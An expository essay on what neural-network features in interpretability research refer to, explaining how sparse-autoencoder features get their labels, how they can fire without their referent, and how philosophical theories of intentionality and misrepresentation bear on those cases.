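# What Neural Network Features Refer To, and What It Means When They Fire Without Their Referent

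## What a feature is, how it gets its label, and how it can fire without the thing named

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Much of the work is finding internal parts that respond to something recognisable and naming them. One part responds to text about coffee, another to the Golden Gate Bridge, another to expressions of grief, and researchers say these parts represent coffee, the bridge and grief. They call such a part a feature and the short description they give it a label. A feature fires when it takes a value clearly above zero.

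A feature sometimes fires when the thing its label names is absent. The network may have made a mistake, or the researchers may have picked the wrong label. It is also possible that nothing has gone wrong, and that a feature labeled "coffee" can be about coffee when none is present, as a shopping list can. Choosing between these explanations requires an account of what it takes for a physical state to be about anything. Philosophers have worked on that question since the nineteenth century, though for minds rather than machines.

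### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Each position in the list is a neuron. At each layer, a language model has one such list for every token (a word or a piece of a word). A list of d numbers is also a point in a space of d dimensions, and a direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each neuron. To measure how far a list of activations h points along a direction φ, researchers multiply the two entry by entry and add up the results. They write this sum as φ · h.

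Early work hoped that single neurons would be enough, one for red and one for dog snouts. Many neurons turned out to respond strongly to several concepts with nothing visibly in common, which researchers call polysemanticity. The leading explanation is superposition: the network encodes more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. An activation is then roughly a sum,

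h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₘφₘ

where αᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input and m is much larger than d. No more than d directions can be mutually perpendicular, so some of the m have to lean towards each other. That has a consequence for false readings. If every direction has length one, reading feature j gives

φⱼ · h ≈ αⱼ + Σ αᵢ(φᵢ · φⱼ), summed over all the other features i

and the second term is whatever leaks in from its neighbours. Suppose a "horse" direction and a "cow" direction overlap by 0.2, and the cow feature is active at strength 10. The horse direction then reads 2 with no horse in the picture. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, caution that superposition is still a hypothesis where large language models are concerned, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons to go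 round.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the overlap. Its encoder E turns h into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder D rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = E(h)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity in z, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Each entry of z has its own direction in the original space, and researchers treat each one as a feature. Nothing in the training specifies what the entries should stand for.

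Researchers label a probe before training it, whereas they label an element of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary after training. To make a probe, they choose a property, such as the grammatical category of a word or whether a statement is true, collect examples with and without it, and train a simple classifier to detect the property from the activations.

Researchers use "feature" for several kinds of internal unit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits among them, and the only trait it gives them in common is that a researcher can intervene on them. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression of" a concept. So the structure has to track the concept, and changing the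 structure has to change behaviour that involves the concept. The phrase "presence or expression" is broad enough to include both a horse in a photograph, which is present, and a horse in a sentence, which is at most expressed.

### How a label is made

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested published claims about features on an open model, Llama 3.1. They used public sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. That makes roughly a million features, too many for anyone to go through by hand, so another language model wrote the labels.

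Researchers first run a large body of text through the network, record how strongly the feature fires at each token, and pick out passages where it fires. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the usual method for vision models, which is similar. Researchers combine a feature's activations across all positions in an image into one score and keep the images with the highest scores. Sometimes they also black out the patches where the feature was inactive, or lay a heat map over the image.

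The passages that activate a feature most strongly are its most clear-cut cases, but *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reported significantly better scores for labels based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths. *DECODE* (2026) accordingly divides the examples into four bands by strength and takes five from each.

A person or, nowadays, an "explainer" model then labels the feature with a few words describing what the chosen examples have in common.

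In the last step, scoring, another model receives the label without the activations and predicts where the feature fires. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives the prompts for three versions of this test. In simulation, the scorer predicts an activation strength from 0 to 10 for each text. In detection, it picks out the texts that the label fits. In fuzzing, it receives texts with certain tokens marked and predicts whether those are the tokens where the feature fires. Scores are decent but some way from perfect. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the median label scored 0.76 out of 1 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection when the explainer was given forty examples, compared with 0.73 and 0.71 when it was given ten.

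These tests judge a scorer's predictions against the feature's actual activations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies dictionaries that span several layers, gives the scorer a sample label, "This activates on words that are about a dog", and a set of text sequences, and then counts false positives and false negatives. If the dog feature fires on a passage about a fox, and the scorer predicts no firing because the passage doesn't mention a dog, the test counts a false negative and the label's score drops. The test never counts the firing itself as a mistake, so a low score may come from either a careless label or a feature that misfires, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

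A label can also score well without being tested on near misses. *DECODE* points out that activating examples show what pattern a feature captures but don't test whether the description is specific to that pattern, so the scorer must also see texts where the feature didn't fire. But *DECODE* draws those texts at random, and a random text is unlikely to include a near miss such as a mule or a zebra.

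*Circuits Updates* (2024), from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes two ways a label can fit a feature badly: low specificity and low sensitivity. Specificity is the probability that the concept is present when the feature fires (statisticians would call this precision), and sensitivity is the probability that the feature fires when the concept is present. False activation, in which a feature fires when what its label names is absent, lowers specificity. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires first finding the concept wherever it occurs. Anthropic had its model Claude search 160,000 snippets of text for four concepts that Anthropic had earlier matched with features. The search found too few examples of the Golden Gate Bridge to use. The features for the other three concepts had low sensitivity and did not fire on most of the snippets that Claude rated as highly relevant.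 The brain science feature, for example, did not fire at all on a passage about the growth of axons.

Labels made this way are based only on activations. As Ronge and colleagues point out, they are independent of any influence the feature has on the model's behaviour. They therefore reflect the "predictive" half of the survey's definition, and the "causally relevant" half has to be tested separately.

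### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is also used confusingly, sometimes for something inside a network and sometimes for something the network detects. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2024) traces this confusion through two of the field's founding papers. The 2020 circuits paper by Chris Olah and colleagues describes features as connected by weights, which places them inside the network, but it also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. The 2022 superposition paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly uses "feature" for things the network detects, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. But it also remarks that curve detectors, which are parts of the network, turn up in many vision models "and so are a feature".

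Williams's remedy is to distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content, as philosophers of mind have long done. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as a dog's head, a curve, or the property of having fur. On a map, the printed line is the vehicle and the course of the river is the content. This distinction separates the question of what a network represents (dogs, or just fluffy-looking things?) from the question of where and in what form it does so. It is safest to use "feature" for the internal item, not for the property of the input.

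*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) still defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, and a feature's activation as the extent to which that pattern is present in the input. Read literally, this definition rules out false activation. If a feature's activation measures the extent to which a horse is present in the input, it can't be high when there is no horse. Distinguishing the vehicle from its content removes the contradiction, because the vehicle can be active when what it represents is absent.

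A label is the researchers' estimate of a feature's content, and a small change in its wording can change whether a firing counts as correct. One feature that Ronge and colleagues examined, number 9463 in layer 18, is labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fires on "coffee" and "espresso" in a paragraph about a café, and also on the German and Japanese translations of that paragraph. Under this label, each of those firings is correct because the paragraph mentions coffee. If the label were just "coffee", every one of them would occur with no coffee present. The shorter label changes the referent, the thing in the world or in the input that the label names, from a kind of word to a kind of drink, while the network stays the same.

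Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. The term has nothing to do with intending to act; a thought that John is a researcher has intentionality, and so does a fear of spiders. What such a state is about is its intentional object, whether or not that object exists. A child who writes to Santa Claus writes to somebody in particular, with a beard and a sleigh, so the letter has an intentional object. It has no referent, at least none with an address. (What sort of thing an intentional object is, or whether it is a thing at all, is a dispute of its own.)

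To call a feature a representation is to say that it is, at least in a modest sense, about something. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that feature-based explanations do this, because they explain a system's behaviour by internal components whose job is to carry content about things outside the system. The paper adds that a component might represent an object or a property, such as horse, or a whole proposition, such as that there is a horse here.

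### A cow at night

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp*, a dialogue between the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, concisely describes the problem of firing without a referent. Petersen says that philosophers who wanted a purely physical account of the mind began much where interpretability researchers have begun. They proposed that a brain state represents whatever it correlates with in the right way, or shares information with. They then ran into the problem of misrepresentation, because people think of things that do not exist and believe things that are false, and a theory of what brain states are about has to allow for both.

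His example is an old one. A man looks out of his window at night, sees a cow, and takes it for a horse. Whatever state of his brain goes with seeing horses has just gone with a cow. On a strict correlation theory that state means "horse, or cow at night", and since the animal outside certainly is a horse or a cow at night, the man has made no mistake. (Philosophers know this as the disjunction problem.)

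Wentworth applies the story to a denoising image generator, which produces a clean picture from a noisy one, and supposes that its activations contain a vector for horses. When the network is given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the horse vector becomes active and the network makes the cleaned-up picture look more like a horse. A researcher would usually look for the horse vector by searching for something that is active if and only if horses are involved. The vector that really is about horses fails this test because it was active for the cow. It may even look polysemantic, as if it represented both horses and certain cows, when the network is only mistaking some cows for horses.

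Wentworth and Petersen conclude from this that most interpretability methods do not address misrepresentation at all, because they rely mostly on correlation. They sketch one possible fix, teleosemantics, which ties what a state represents to what it has the function of representing, in the sense that a heart has the function of pumping blood. Wentworth says he does not necessarily think it is the right fix.

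The conclusion fairly describes the labelling procedure, which cannot record that a feature was wrong. It less clearly describes the field as a whole, because researchers also change features and watch what the network does next, as the survey's definition requires. Those experiments may or may not be able to identify the mistaken firings. The example is also hypothetical, and Wentworth calls it a likely oversimplification.

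A comment under the dialogue raises a possibility that the story leaves out. The researcher sees the network's horse detector only through an element of a sparse autoencoder, which training may have distorted. In that case, the feature fires at the cow although the network's own detector does not, and the error is a mismeasurement. The commenter adds that later layers may correct the error, so a fault in one component need not be a fault in the network.

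Petersen raises a broader doubt. When a classifier calls a raccoon a cat, people say it is wrong because they are applying their own standard, that it should pick out real cats. A language model that writes "Santa exists" may be predicting the next word well. Misrepresentation in the philosophers' sense is a state's failure by its own standard, and it is an open question whether a network's features have such a standard. "False activation" is a more cautious term because it means only that the feature fired without its referent, whether or not the network made an error.

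### Five ways to fire without the thing

False activations are a mixed lot, and an argument that works for one kind often fails for another.

The cow is a case of the wrong trigger, because the horse feature fires at an object that is present but only resembles a horse. Petersen's other example is a neuron that responds to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also to a picture of an impersonator. Language models have cruder versions. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled "references to coffee" that fires on "coffin", apparently because both words begin with the token "coff". Here it is much more tempting than with the cow to say that the label is wrong.

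When a horse feature fires on a text about horses, no horse is present, but the model hasn't mistaken anything for one. This is normal for a language model, because its whole input is words. If firing at a word like "horse" were an error, almost everything the model does would be an error. The café paragraph is an example, and it also shows that whether a feature has fired without the thing its label names can depend on whether the label names the thing itself or a mention of it.

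Santa Claus is an awkward case for any theory that starts from correlation. A text can mention him, as it can mention a horse, but no input could ever have contained him. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, so a variable that never changes shares no information with anything. Because Santa Claus is never present, his presence shares no information with the feature, however reliably the feature responds to red suits and reindeer. Petersen admits to being confused about how to apply this case to networks.

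Researchers can also force a feature to fire by raising its value while the network runs, which they call steering. The input doesn't need to contain anything that matches the label. Ronge and colleagues raised their coffee feature while Llama was completing "My favorite drink is", and the model wrote about coffee instead of margaritas, which it had written about without steering. If that firing was about coffee, it was so even though neither coffee nor any mention of it had caused the feature to fire.

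Finally, a feature can have several unrelated triggers. The classic example, which Williams quotes from the circuits paper, is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the eyes and whiskers of cats, to furry legs and to the shiny fronts of cars, with no subtle property common to all of them. If the neuron is labelled "cat", it fires falsely at every car, but a longer label that included cars would remove this error. Other features only seem to have unrelated triggers. Llama has a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", and Ronge and colleagues found that it also fires on text about a photographer setting the exposure of a sunset shot. The feature responds to the word "exposure" in any context, which is why it fires on all three topics.

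A horse feature that fires on a cow is harder to explain away. Suppose one feature represents horses but fires by mistake on cows in the dark, and another represents either horses or cows in the dark. The same pictures activate both, so both would have the same examples, label and score.

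## Conceptual analysis: when a firing claims that something is there

Calling it a mistake when the horse feature fires at a cow assumes that a firing can be true or false. Many meaningful things, such as single words, can't be. Someone in a field of cows who says only "horse" has said something odd but not yet false, while the sentence "There is a horse here" would be false. So whether the firing is a mistake depends on whether it works like the word or like the sentence.

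### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

In philosophers' terms, the word "horse" expresses a concept, and the sentence "there is a horse here" expresses a proposition. On one standard view, propositions are built out of concepts and, unlike concepts, are true or false. People take various attitudes to propositions, such as believing them, wanting them to be true, or supposing them for the sake of argument.

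In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) uses this vocabulary to sort interpretability research. Conceptual interpretability looks for the concepts a system is using, while propositional interpretability looks for propositions and the system's attitudes to them. Knowing only which concepts are active can leave out crucial information, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition still leaves the attitude open, since a system that represents a war breaking out may believe that it has happened or have it as a goal.

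Most feature labels name concepts. For instance, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet fires on passages that mention the bridge and on pictures of it. Chalmers suggests running a sparse autoencoder while a model works and logging the active features at every token. One entry might be "horse, field, night". The entry could be an inaccurate record of the network, but it can't be a false statement about a field because it only lists concepts.

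Some features don't fit this pattern. The content of a feature that fires on unsafe code may be a whole proposition, that this code is unsafe. Another feature fires when the model is being sycophantic. As Chalmers points out, one can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so this feature may reflect a trait of the model and not a concept it is using. A false activation of a feature labeled "sycophancy" could therefore be a firing when nothing in the text concerns flattery, or a firing when the model is being frank.

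A network that represents propositions also has to bind concepts together, which a horse feature does not do on its own. "The horse chased the dog" and "the dog chased the horse" use the same concepts but bind them differently. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues in which one probe finds names in the activations, a second finds countries, and a third identifies which name goes with which country, as in LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

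The attitude matters because some attitudes are mistaken when their proposition is false and others aren't. A thermostat in a cold room plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. The temperature isn't 70, but that doesn't make the goal mistaken. Chalmers calls such states generalized propositional attitudes and defines them so that having them doesn't require a mind. Similarly, someone who supposes that it is raining, to work out whether a match would go ahead, isn't mistaken if it is dry. So a firing counts as an error about the world only if it contributes to a proposition that the network uses roughly as people use their beliefs.

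### Content and target

Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, shows how a fragment of a proposition can take part in a claim. This suggests that a single feature can be wrong, even though "horse" is at most such a fragment.

Cummins's main example is a chess program that represents positions as grids. While looking ahead, the program needs a grid for the position that a certain series of moves would produce. It instead builds a grid for a different position, a stalemate, and therefore rejects the move it was considering. The grid represents the stalemate position perfectly well. Cummins calls that position the grid's content, and he calls the position that the program needed to represent the target. Error is a mismatch between the two, and it is possible only because different things determine them. The target depends on the job of the mechanism that produced the grid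 and on the state of the world, regardless of what the grid depicts.

The program need not contain any data structure that means "these moves lead to a stalemate". It contains a grid, which represents a position, and a storage slot reserved for the position after the moves. Putting the grid in the slot is what Cummins calls an application, and the application has the content of a full proposition:

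application content = f(represented content, target)

If the program puts the same grid in the slot for the current position, the proposition changes but the grid doesn't. A horse feature could work the same way. Its own content might be just *horse*, and the rest of "there is a horse here" might come from the role its firing plays.

On this account, error differs from falsehood because it depends on what a mechanism has the job of representing, which is called its target. Suppose Pavlov's dog hears a bell and produces an internal representation of food. This is not an error if the target is what comes next, but it is if the target is the current sound. The example suits language models well because they are trained largely to predict the next token. Suppose a model has read "A horse! A horse! My kingdom for a" and its horse feature is active at the final "a". The firing is correct if the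 target is the next word, but an error if the target is the current one.

Cummins also writes that a representation means its content but only a use of it has a target, and he reserves "intentionality" for the relation between the use and the target. If so, we would need to know what a firing is for, as well as the feature's content, to say what the firing is about.

### Detection in an image classifier

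Image classifiers, networks trained to assign pictures to categories, are the easiest case because their features plausibly work as detectors. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, discusses Cummins's remark that the simplest detectors just "light up" in the presence of their targets. This signal has hardly any content of its own, perhaps a yes or a no. The rest comes from what the detector is supposed to detect. A smoke alarm and an oven timer could make the same beep, but one would mean that there is a fire and the other that the cake is done.

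If a horse feature in a classifier is a detector, its firing means "there is a horse here", where "here" is the picture. Firing at a picture of a cow at night is then an error, provided that the feature's job is to detect horses and not horses or cows in the dark. The distinction between content and target explains what an error would be, but it can't determine which job the feature has.

Frequent false activations do not necessarily show that a feature's label is wrong. In the chapter *More about Error*, Cummins calls an error forced when the system has no correct representation available. A classifier that has categories for horses and cows but none for mules has to get every mule wrong. If it calls a cow a horse, the error is unforced. A system may also do better by tolerating some errors. A field mouse that often takes crows for hawks wastes some energy, but a slower and more accurate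 mouse might be eaten. The mouse is still wrong about the crows. Likewise, a feature that often fires when no horse is present may still be a horse detector with a low threshold.

The detector reading is less secure for the horse vector that fires at a cow in Wentworth's denoising network. The firing can be read as a false report that the picture shows a horse, or as an instruction to draw a horse, which the network then carries out. Millikan and Cummins disagree about this sort of case. Cummins holds that an application has its content before it acquires its role, such as belief or desire. Millikan holds that the role helps to determine the content, by different rules for states that report and states that direct. Her view seems to fit better when a feature's firing is a single number. The grid has squares and pieces that can correspond to those on a board, but a single number has no parts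 to correspond to a horse's, so the difference between a report of a horse and an instruction to draw one has to come from how the rest of the network uses the number.

### Four sentences about a horse

In a language model, the same feature may fire when the text asserts that there is a horse, denies it, asks about it, tells a story about one, or merely mentions the word. The label "horse" doesn't specify which of these cases count as a horse being present. For text, "present" can mean that the word occurs, that horses are the topic, that the text states that there is a horse, or that there actually is one.

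Suppose a feature fires on all four texts below, and no horse is near the writer. The table gives the verdict on each firing under each reading of the label.

| Reading of "horse" | "A horse is here" | "No horse is here" | "Imagine a horse" | "The word *horse*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word occurs | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Horses are the topic | correct | correct | correct | false activation |
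| The text states that a horse is present | correct | false activation | false activation | false activation |
| There is a horse in the world | false activation | false activation | false activation | false activation |

The number of false activations ranges from zero to four, but some of the verdicts are debatable. A lenient judge might say that a phrase about the word "horse" is on the topic of horses. A story that begins "there was once a horse" states that there was a horse, but only within the story, so anyone applying the third reading has to decide whether fiction counts.

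The reading in the last row gives the strangest results. If a horse wanders up to the writer, all four verdicts change to "correct", including the one on "No horse is here", because they depend only on whether a horse is in the field, not on what the text says about it. The reading also suits "Imagine a horse" poorly, since that sentence isn't meant to describe the writer's surroundings. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar difficulty for any account that equates representing something with carrying information about it. Imagination doesn't concern the actual state of the world, so it is unclear what the information would be about.

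Researchers who write labels mostly use the first two readings without saying so. The label "mentions of coffee and related terms", for example, requires only a mention. That is sensible for predicting when a feature fires, but a correct label is then compatible with almost any view of what the model represents as true.

One of Cummins's examples suggests a target better suited to text. He imagines a mechanism in a language-understanding system whose job is to represent the meaning of the current sentence. If the sentence means that Scrooge is rich and the mechanism produces a representation that means "I am rich", that is an error, even if I am rich. By this standard, the horse feature fires correctly on "No horse is here", because *horse* is part of what that sentence means. Something else in the activations has to represent the "no". The coffee feature fires in error on "coffin", if its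 content is *coffee*, because coffee is not part of the meaning of a sentence about coffins. The standard therefore distinguishes two firings that the last row of the table treats alike. It applies to a real model only if some part of the model has the job that Cummins describes. Chalmers finds it tricky to say whether the attitudes of pure language models are mainly about words or also about the world.

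If the horse feature contributes to sentence meaning in this way, its firing is not a claim about a horse. Only a larger state, which binds *horse* to *here* and marks whether that combination holds, could be false in the way that "A horse is here" can be false. Researchers have found something closer to such a state in a network trained on the board game Othello, in work that Chalmers describes. They trained a probe to detect from the activations whether square e4 held a black tile. When they changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. The counterpart for the horse would be a state that differs between "A horse is here" and "No horse is here", and that researchers could change to make the model write about an empty field.

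### Attitudes and behaviour

Even a state of that kind would not show whether the model treats the represented object as real. To continue a story consistently, a model has to track where the story's horse is, and it may use the same machinery as it would for a horse it treated as real.

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) raises this difficulty for attempts to find beliefs by looking inside a model. Such attempts usually list criteria for belief and look for an internal state that meets them. One list requires that the states be mostly true, fit together, turn up across many subjects, and guide what the system does. Friedman and Duede reply that a different attitude, acceptance, can meet the same criteria. To accept a proposition is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it, as a barrister may accept in court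 that her client is innocent. Philosophers distinguish the two by varying the circumstances. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, whereas an acceptance shifts with the practical stakes. A probe for truth is too coarse to detect that difference, so researchers have to change the stakes or the evidence and watch what the model does.

Defenders of the internal approach can answer that they have more evidence than people studying human minds have ever had. Friedman and Duede quote Goldstein and Levinstein, who concede that the behavioural evidence about language models is limited but add that "we have perfect internal access" to them. This reply is weak on its own, because perfect access would give us the horse feature's value on all four texts, but we couldn't tell from those values whether the model believes, supposes or merely mentions anything.

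Chalmers has a stronger one. He contrasts two programs from the 1970s for working out what a person believes and wants. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the person. For a neural network, the equivalent of Lewis's program starts from its inputs, outputs and history as well as its structure, weights and activations. Researchers who have the weights can run the network in as many contexts as they like, so the evidence includes how it behaves when the stakes change. An interpreter can also treat acceptance or supposition as a separate attitude instead of classing every state as a belief.

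This reply grants most of the objection. Researchers do have to test behaviour across contexts, and Friedman and Duede want to combine such tests with mechanistic tools. The objection does show, however, that researchers can't infer an attitude directly from a record of activations. To find out whether a model that has read "A horse is here" takes there to be a horse, they could tell it that the speaker is a known liar, or that the line comes from a play, and then ask whether anyone needs to buy hay. The horse feature might fire just as strongly in every version, while the model's answer about the hay changed.

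## Arguments from absent and non-existent objects: whether being about something is a relation

The concept *horse* and the claim that there is a horse here are both about horses, though only the claim can be false. Being about horses looks like a relation between a state and some animals, much as being taller is a relation between two people. Unlike a horse feature, however, a Santa Claus feature has nothing to be related to, because Santa Claus doesn't exist.

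### Brentano's puzzle

Franz Brentano introduced this difficulty to modern philosophy in 1874, when he wrote that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself". In love something is loved, and in judgment something is affirmed or denied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* divides his proposal into three theses: mental states are directed towards things other than themselves, these things have what he called "intentional inexistence", and all mental states and nothing else are directed in this way. Scholars still disagree over whether "inexistence" means existence in the mind or non-existence.

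If Brentano was right that only mental states are about things, a feature can be about horses only if it is a mental state or borrows its aboutness from minds. Signposts and pictures seem to borrow theirs from the people who make them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains. Bourget and Mendelovici, in *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, call the mental kind original intentionality and the borrowed kind derived intentionality. Non-existence is a puzzle for both, since a child can think of Santa Claus and a Christmas card can show him, even though he doesn't exist.

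In 1911 Brentano compared thinking with ordinary relations. If one thing is larger than another, both exist. If someone thinks of something, the thinker must exist but the object need not. His comparison yields three claims that can't all be true:

1. People can think about things that do not exist.
2. Thinking about something is a relation to it.
3. A relation holds only if everything it relates exists.

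Under the third claim, related things must exist but need not be near each other. A horse in Mongolia can be taller than a horse in Kentucky. So a relational theory has no special problem with a horse feature that fires when no horse is nearby, but it does have one with a Santa Claus feature, because Santa Claus doesn't exist.

Of the authors discussed below, only Wentworth and Petersen write about neural networks, in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. The others write about minds and don't apply their theories to features, so doing that is an extrapolation.

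### Relations to ordinary things

On what Bourget and Mendelovici call the naive view, thinking about something is a relation to the ordinary thing itself. In their dialogue's running example, when a fan thinks about the singer Justin Bieber, Bieber himself is part of what the fan thinks. The view fits how people talk and how thinking seems from the inside. Those who hold it accept the second and third claims, so they have to reject the first.

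The thought that Santa Claus is jolly differs in content from the thought that Pegasus is jolly. Two thoughts with no content couldn't differ in this way, which counts against a defender's reply that thoughts of Santa Claus only seem to have content. On this view, if a model has one feature for Santa Claus and another for Pegasus, the right label for both would be "represents nothing", and anyone who used those labels to predict the model's behaviour would do badly.

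The defender might instead say that only thoughts of existing things are relations, and that thoughts of Santa Claus work in some other way. One of Bourget and Mendelovici's characters replies that this is ad hoc, because the two kinds of thought seem alike on introspection and play similar roles in reasoning and behaviour. The point about introspection has no obvious counterpart for a network, but the point about similar roles does, since researchers find, label and steer a feature in the same way whether or not its referent exists.

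It is also unclear how a relation to a distant thing could affect a thinker. What people represent affects what they do next, but relations such as living on the same planet as Bieber do not. Each layer of a network computes its output from the activations it receives, so if every horse died overnight, the horse feature would have the same effects the next morning. The naive view can still count horses as the feature's content, but the relation to them would then explain nothing about what the network does with the feature.

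### Objects that do not exist

Alexius Meinong, a student of Brentano's, kept the first two claims and gave up the third. On his view there are objects that do not exist, and people can stand in relations to them. For Meinong, Santa Claus is one of these objects, and he has a beard and a sleigh even though he does not exist.

The best argument for non-existent objects comes from inferences that seem valid. If Cleopatra kissed Caesar, she kissed something. If the ancient Greeks worshipped Zeus, it seems to follow in the same way that they worshipped something. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the difficulties Meinong's opponents face in resisting this argument. On Bertrand Russell's theory, for instance, "Modern criminologists admire Sherlock Holmes" is false, although it seems true.

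Russell objected to the company Santa Claus would have to keep. Meinong seems to have supposed that for any group of properties there is an object that has them, which yields golden mountains and round squares. It also threatens to yield an existing Santa Claus, if existence is one of the properties in the group. Terence Parsons repaired the theory in 1980 by dividing properties into two sorts. Ordinary ones, such as having a beard, help to determine which object something is. Existence does not, and neither do properties such as being thought about. Parsons then writes "there are things that do not exist" without contradiction as

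∃x ¬E!x

where ∃ ranges over all objects and E! picks out those that exist.

Even the repaired theory does little to explain what a feature represents. A non-existent object can't influence a network's training or appear in its input, so something else has to determine which object the feature is related to. A Santa Claus feature has many candidates, including a bearded man with eight reindeer and another with nine, and the stories in the training data differ on the number. A researcher who says that the feature represents a non-existent man still has to specify which one.

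Tim Crane's *The Objects of Thought* (2013) also allows true thoughts about things that do not exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account distinguishes properties that depend on representation from natural or substantial ones. Being famous plausibly depends on representation, since people become famous by being thought and talked about. It can therefore be true that Santa Claus is famous, even though he has never had a weight. Unlike Meinong, Crane gives up the second claim. Bourget and Mendelovici report that he takes intentionality to be primitive and non-relational. On this view, a thought can be about Santa Claus, and so have him as its intentional object, without any relation to him.

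This view preserves ordinary ways of talking, and it would allow "represents Santa Claus" to be true of a feature without requiring any entity for the feature to be related to. The main difficulty is that it treats being about something as primitive. If nothing more basic explains why a state is about Santa Claus, researchers have nothing to look for in a network to determine whether one of its features is about Santa Claus.

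### Abstract contents

Most philosophers since Gottlob Frege and Russell have continued to treat thinking of something as a relation, but as a relation to something abstract. On this view, which Bourget prefers, a thought of Santa Claus is a relation to something like a cluster of properties or the proposition that a bearded man lives at the North Pole. The abstract thing exists outside space and time, whether or not anyone thinks of it, so the thought doesn't require a bearded man to exist. The thoughts of Santa Claus and Pegasus differ because they are relations to different abstract things.

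Russell extended this account to names by treating "Santa Claus" as short for a description, perhaps "the man with the flying reindeer". "Santa Claus does not exist" then means that there is not exactly one man with flying reindeer, which is true and refers to nobody.

A common objection is that people don't want or fear anything abstract. A thirsty man, for example, wants a beer rather than a proposition. The defender answers that he wants it to be the case that he has a beer, and if that proposition comes true, the beer he has will be concrete. The objection that the theory posits too much is harder to answer. The theory can construct Santa Claus from properties that real things have, such as being bearded. But some thinkable properties may be both simple and possessed by nothing at all (Bourget and Mendelovici's example is redness as people experience it), and then the theory needs properties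 that exist without ever having had an instance. Bourget thinks this is a minor commitment to accept in return for an explanation of intentionality.

Mendelovici doubts that appealing to abstract objects helps. If it was mysterious how a relation to a distant singer could affect someone's mind, it is at least as mysterious how a relation to something outside space and time could. Bourget's side of the dialogue answers that having a property may itself be a relation to something abstract, and having properties certainly makes a difference to objects. Mendelovici replies that having a property may not be a relation at all, and that a second such relation would still be mysterious.

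A feature's relation to a property can be understood more modestly, by comparison with measurement. When a thermometer reads 20 degrees, we use the number 20 to identify which of many states the thermometer is in, but the number has no effect on it. The word "horse" in a label could likewise assign a property to a feature as a way of identifying the network's state. We then don't need to explain how the property influences the network, but the property only classifies the state. Bourget makes the stronger claim that a relation to abstract things is part of what makes a mental state what it is.

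This view also limits the use of correlation, because an abstract property doesn't vary from input to input. Only its instances are present on some inputs and absent from others, and the property of being Santa Claus has no instances.

### Representing without a relation

The remaining option is to deny that thinking about something is a relation. Kriegel (2016) argues in *Brentano's Mature Theory of Intentionality* that Brentano eventually took this view.

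In Kriegel's reconstruction of Brentano's argument, a relational statement is one that can be true as it stands only if all its apparent names refer to something. "Jimmy argued with Johnny" can't be true if there is no Johnny. At most, it could be true that Jimmy would have argued with him if he had existed. "Hobbits are cuter than dragons" is short for "if there were hobbits and dragons, the hobbits would be cuter". But "Jimmy is thinking of Bigfoot" isn't relational, because it is true as it stands even though there is no Bigfoot. It doesn't mean that Jimmy would be thinking of Bigfoot if there were one.

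But some statements about intentional states pass the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that nobody can see a person who isn't there or know something false. Brentano's argument works for thinking, wanting and imagining, but less well for seeing and knowing. The verbs researchers use to describe features differ in the same way. "This feature detected a horse" implies that there was a horse, while "this feature represented a horse" doesn't. So a paper that uses both verbs is sometimes describing a relation and sometimes describing something that may not be one.

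According to adverbialism, thinking of dragons is thinking in a certain way, "dragon-wise", rather than standing in a relation to dragons. As Kriegel reads him, Brentano preferred to classify the thinker, so that someone who thinks of dragons is a dragon-thinker, one kind of thinker. The word "dragon" specifies the kind without implying that dragons exist. People describe thoughts by their objects because they have no better way to do it. They describe a correct thought by its object, and an incorrect one by the object it would have if it were correct.

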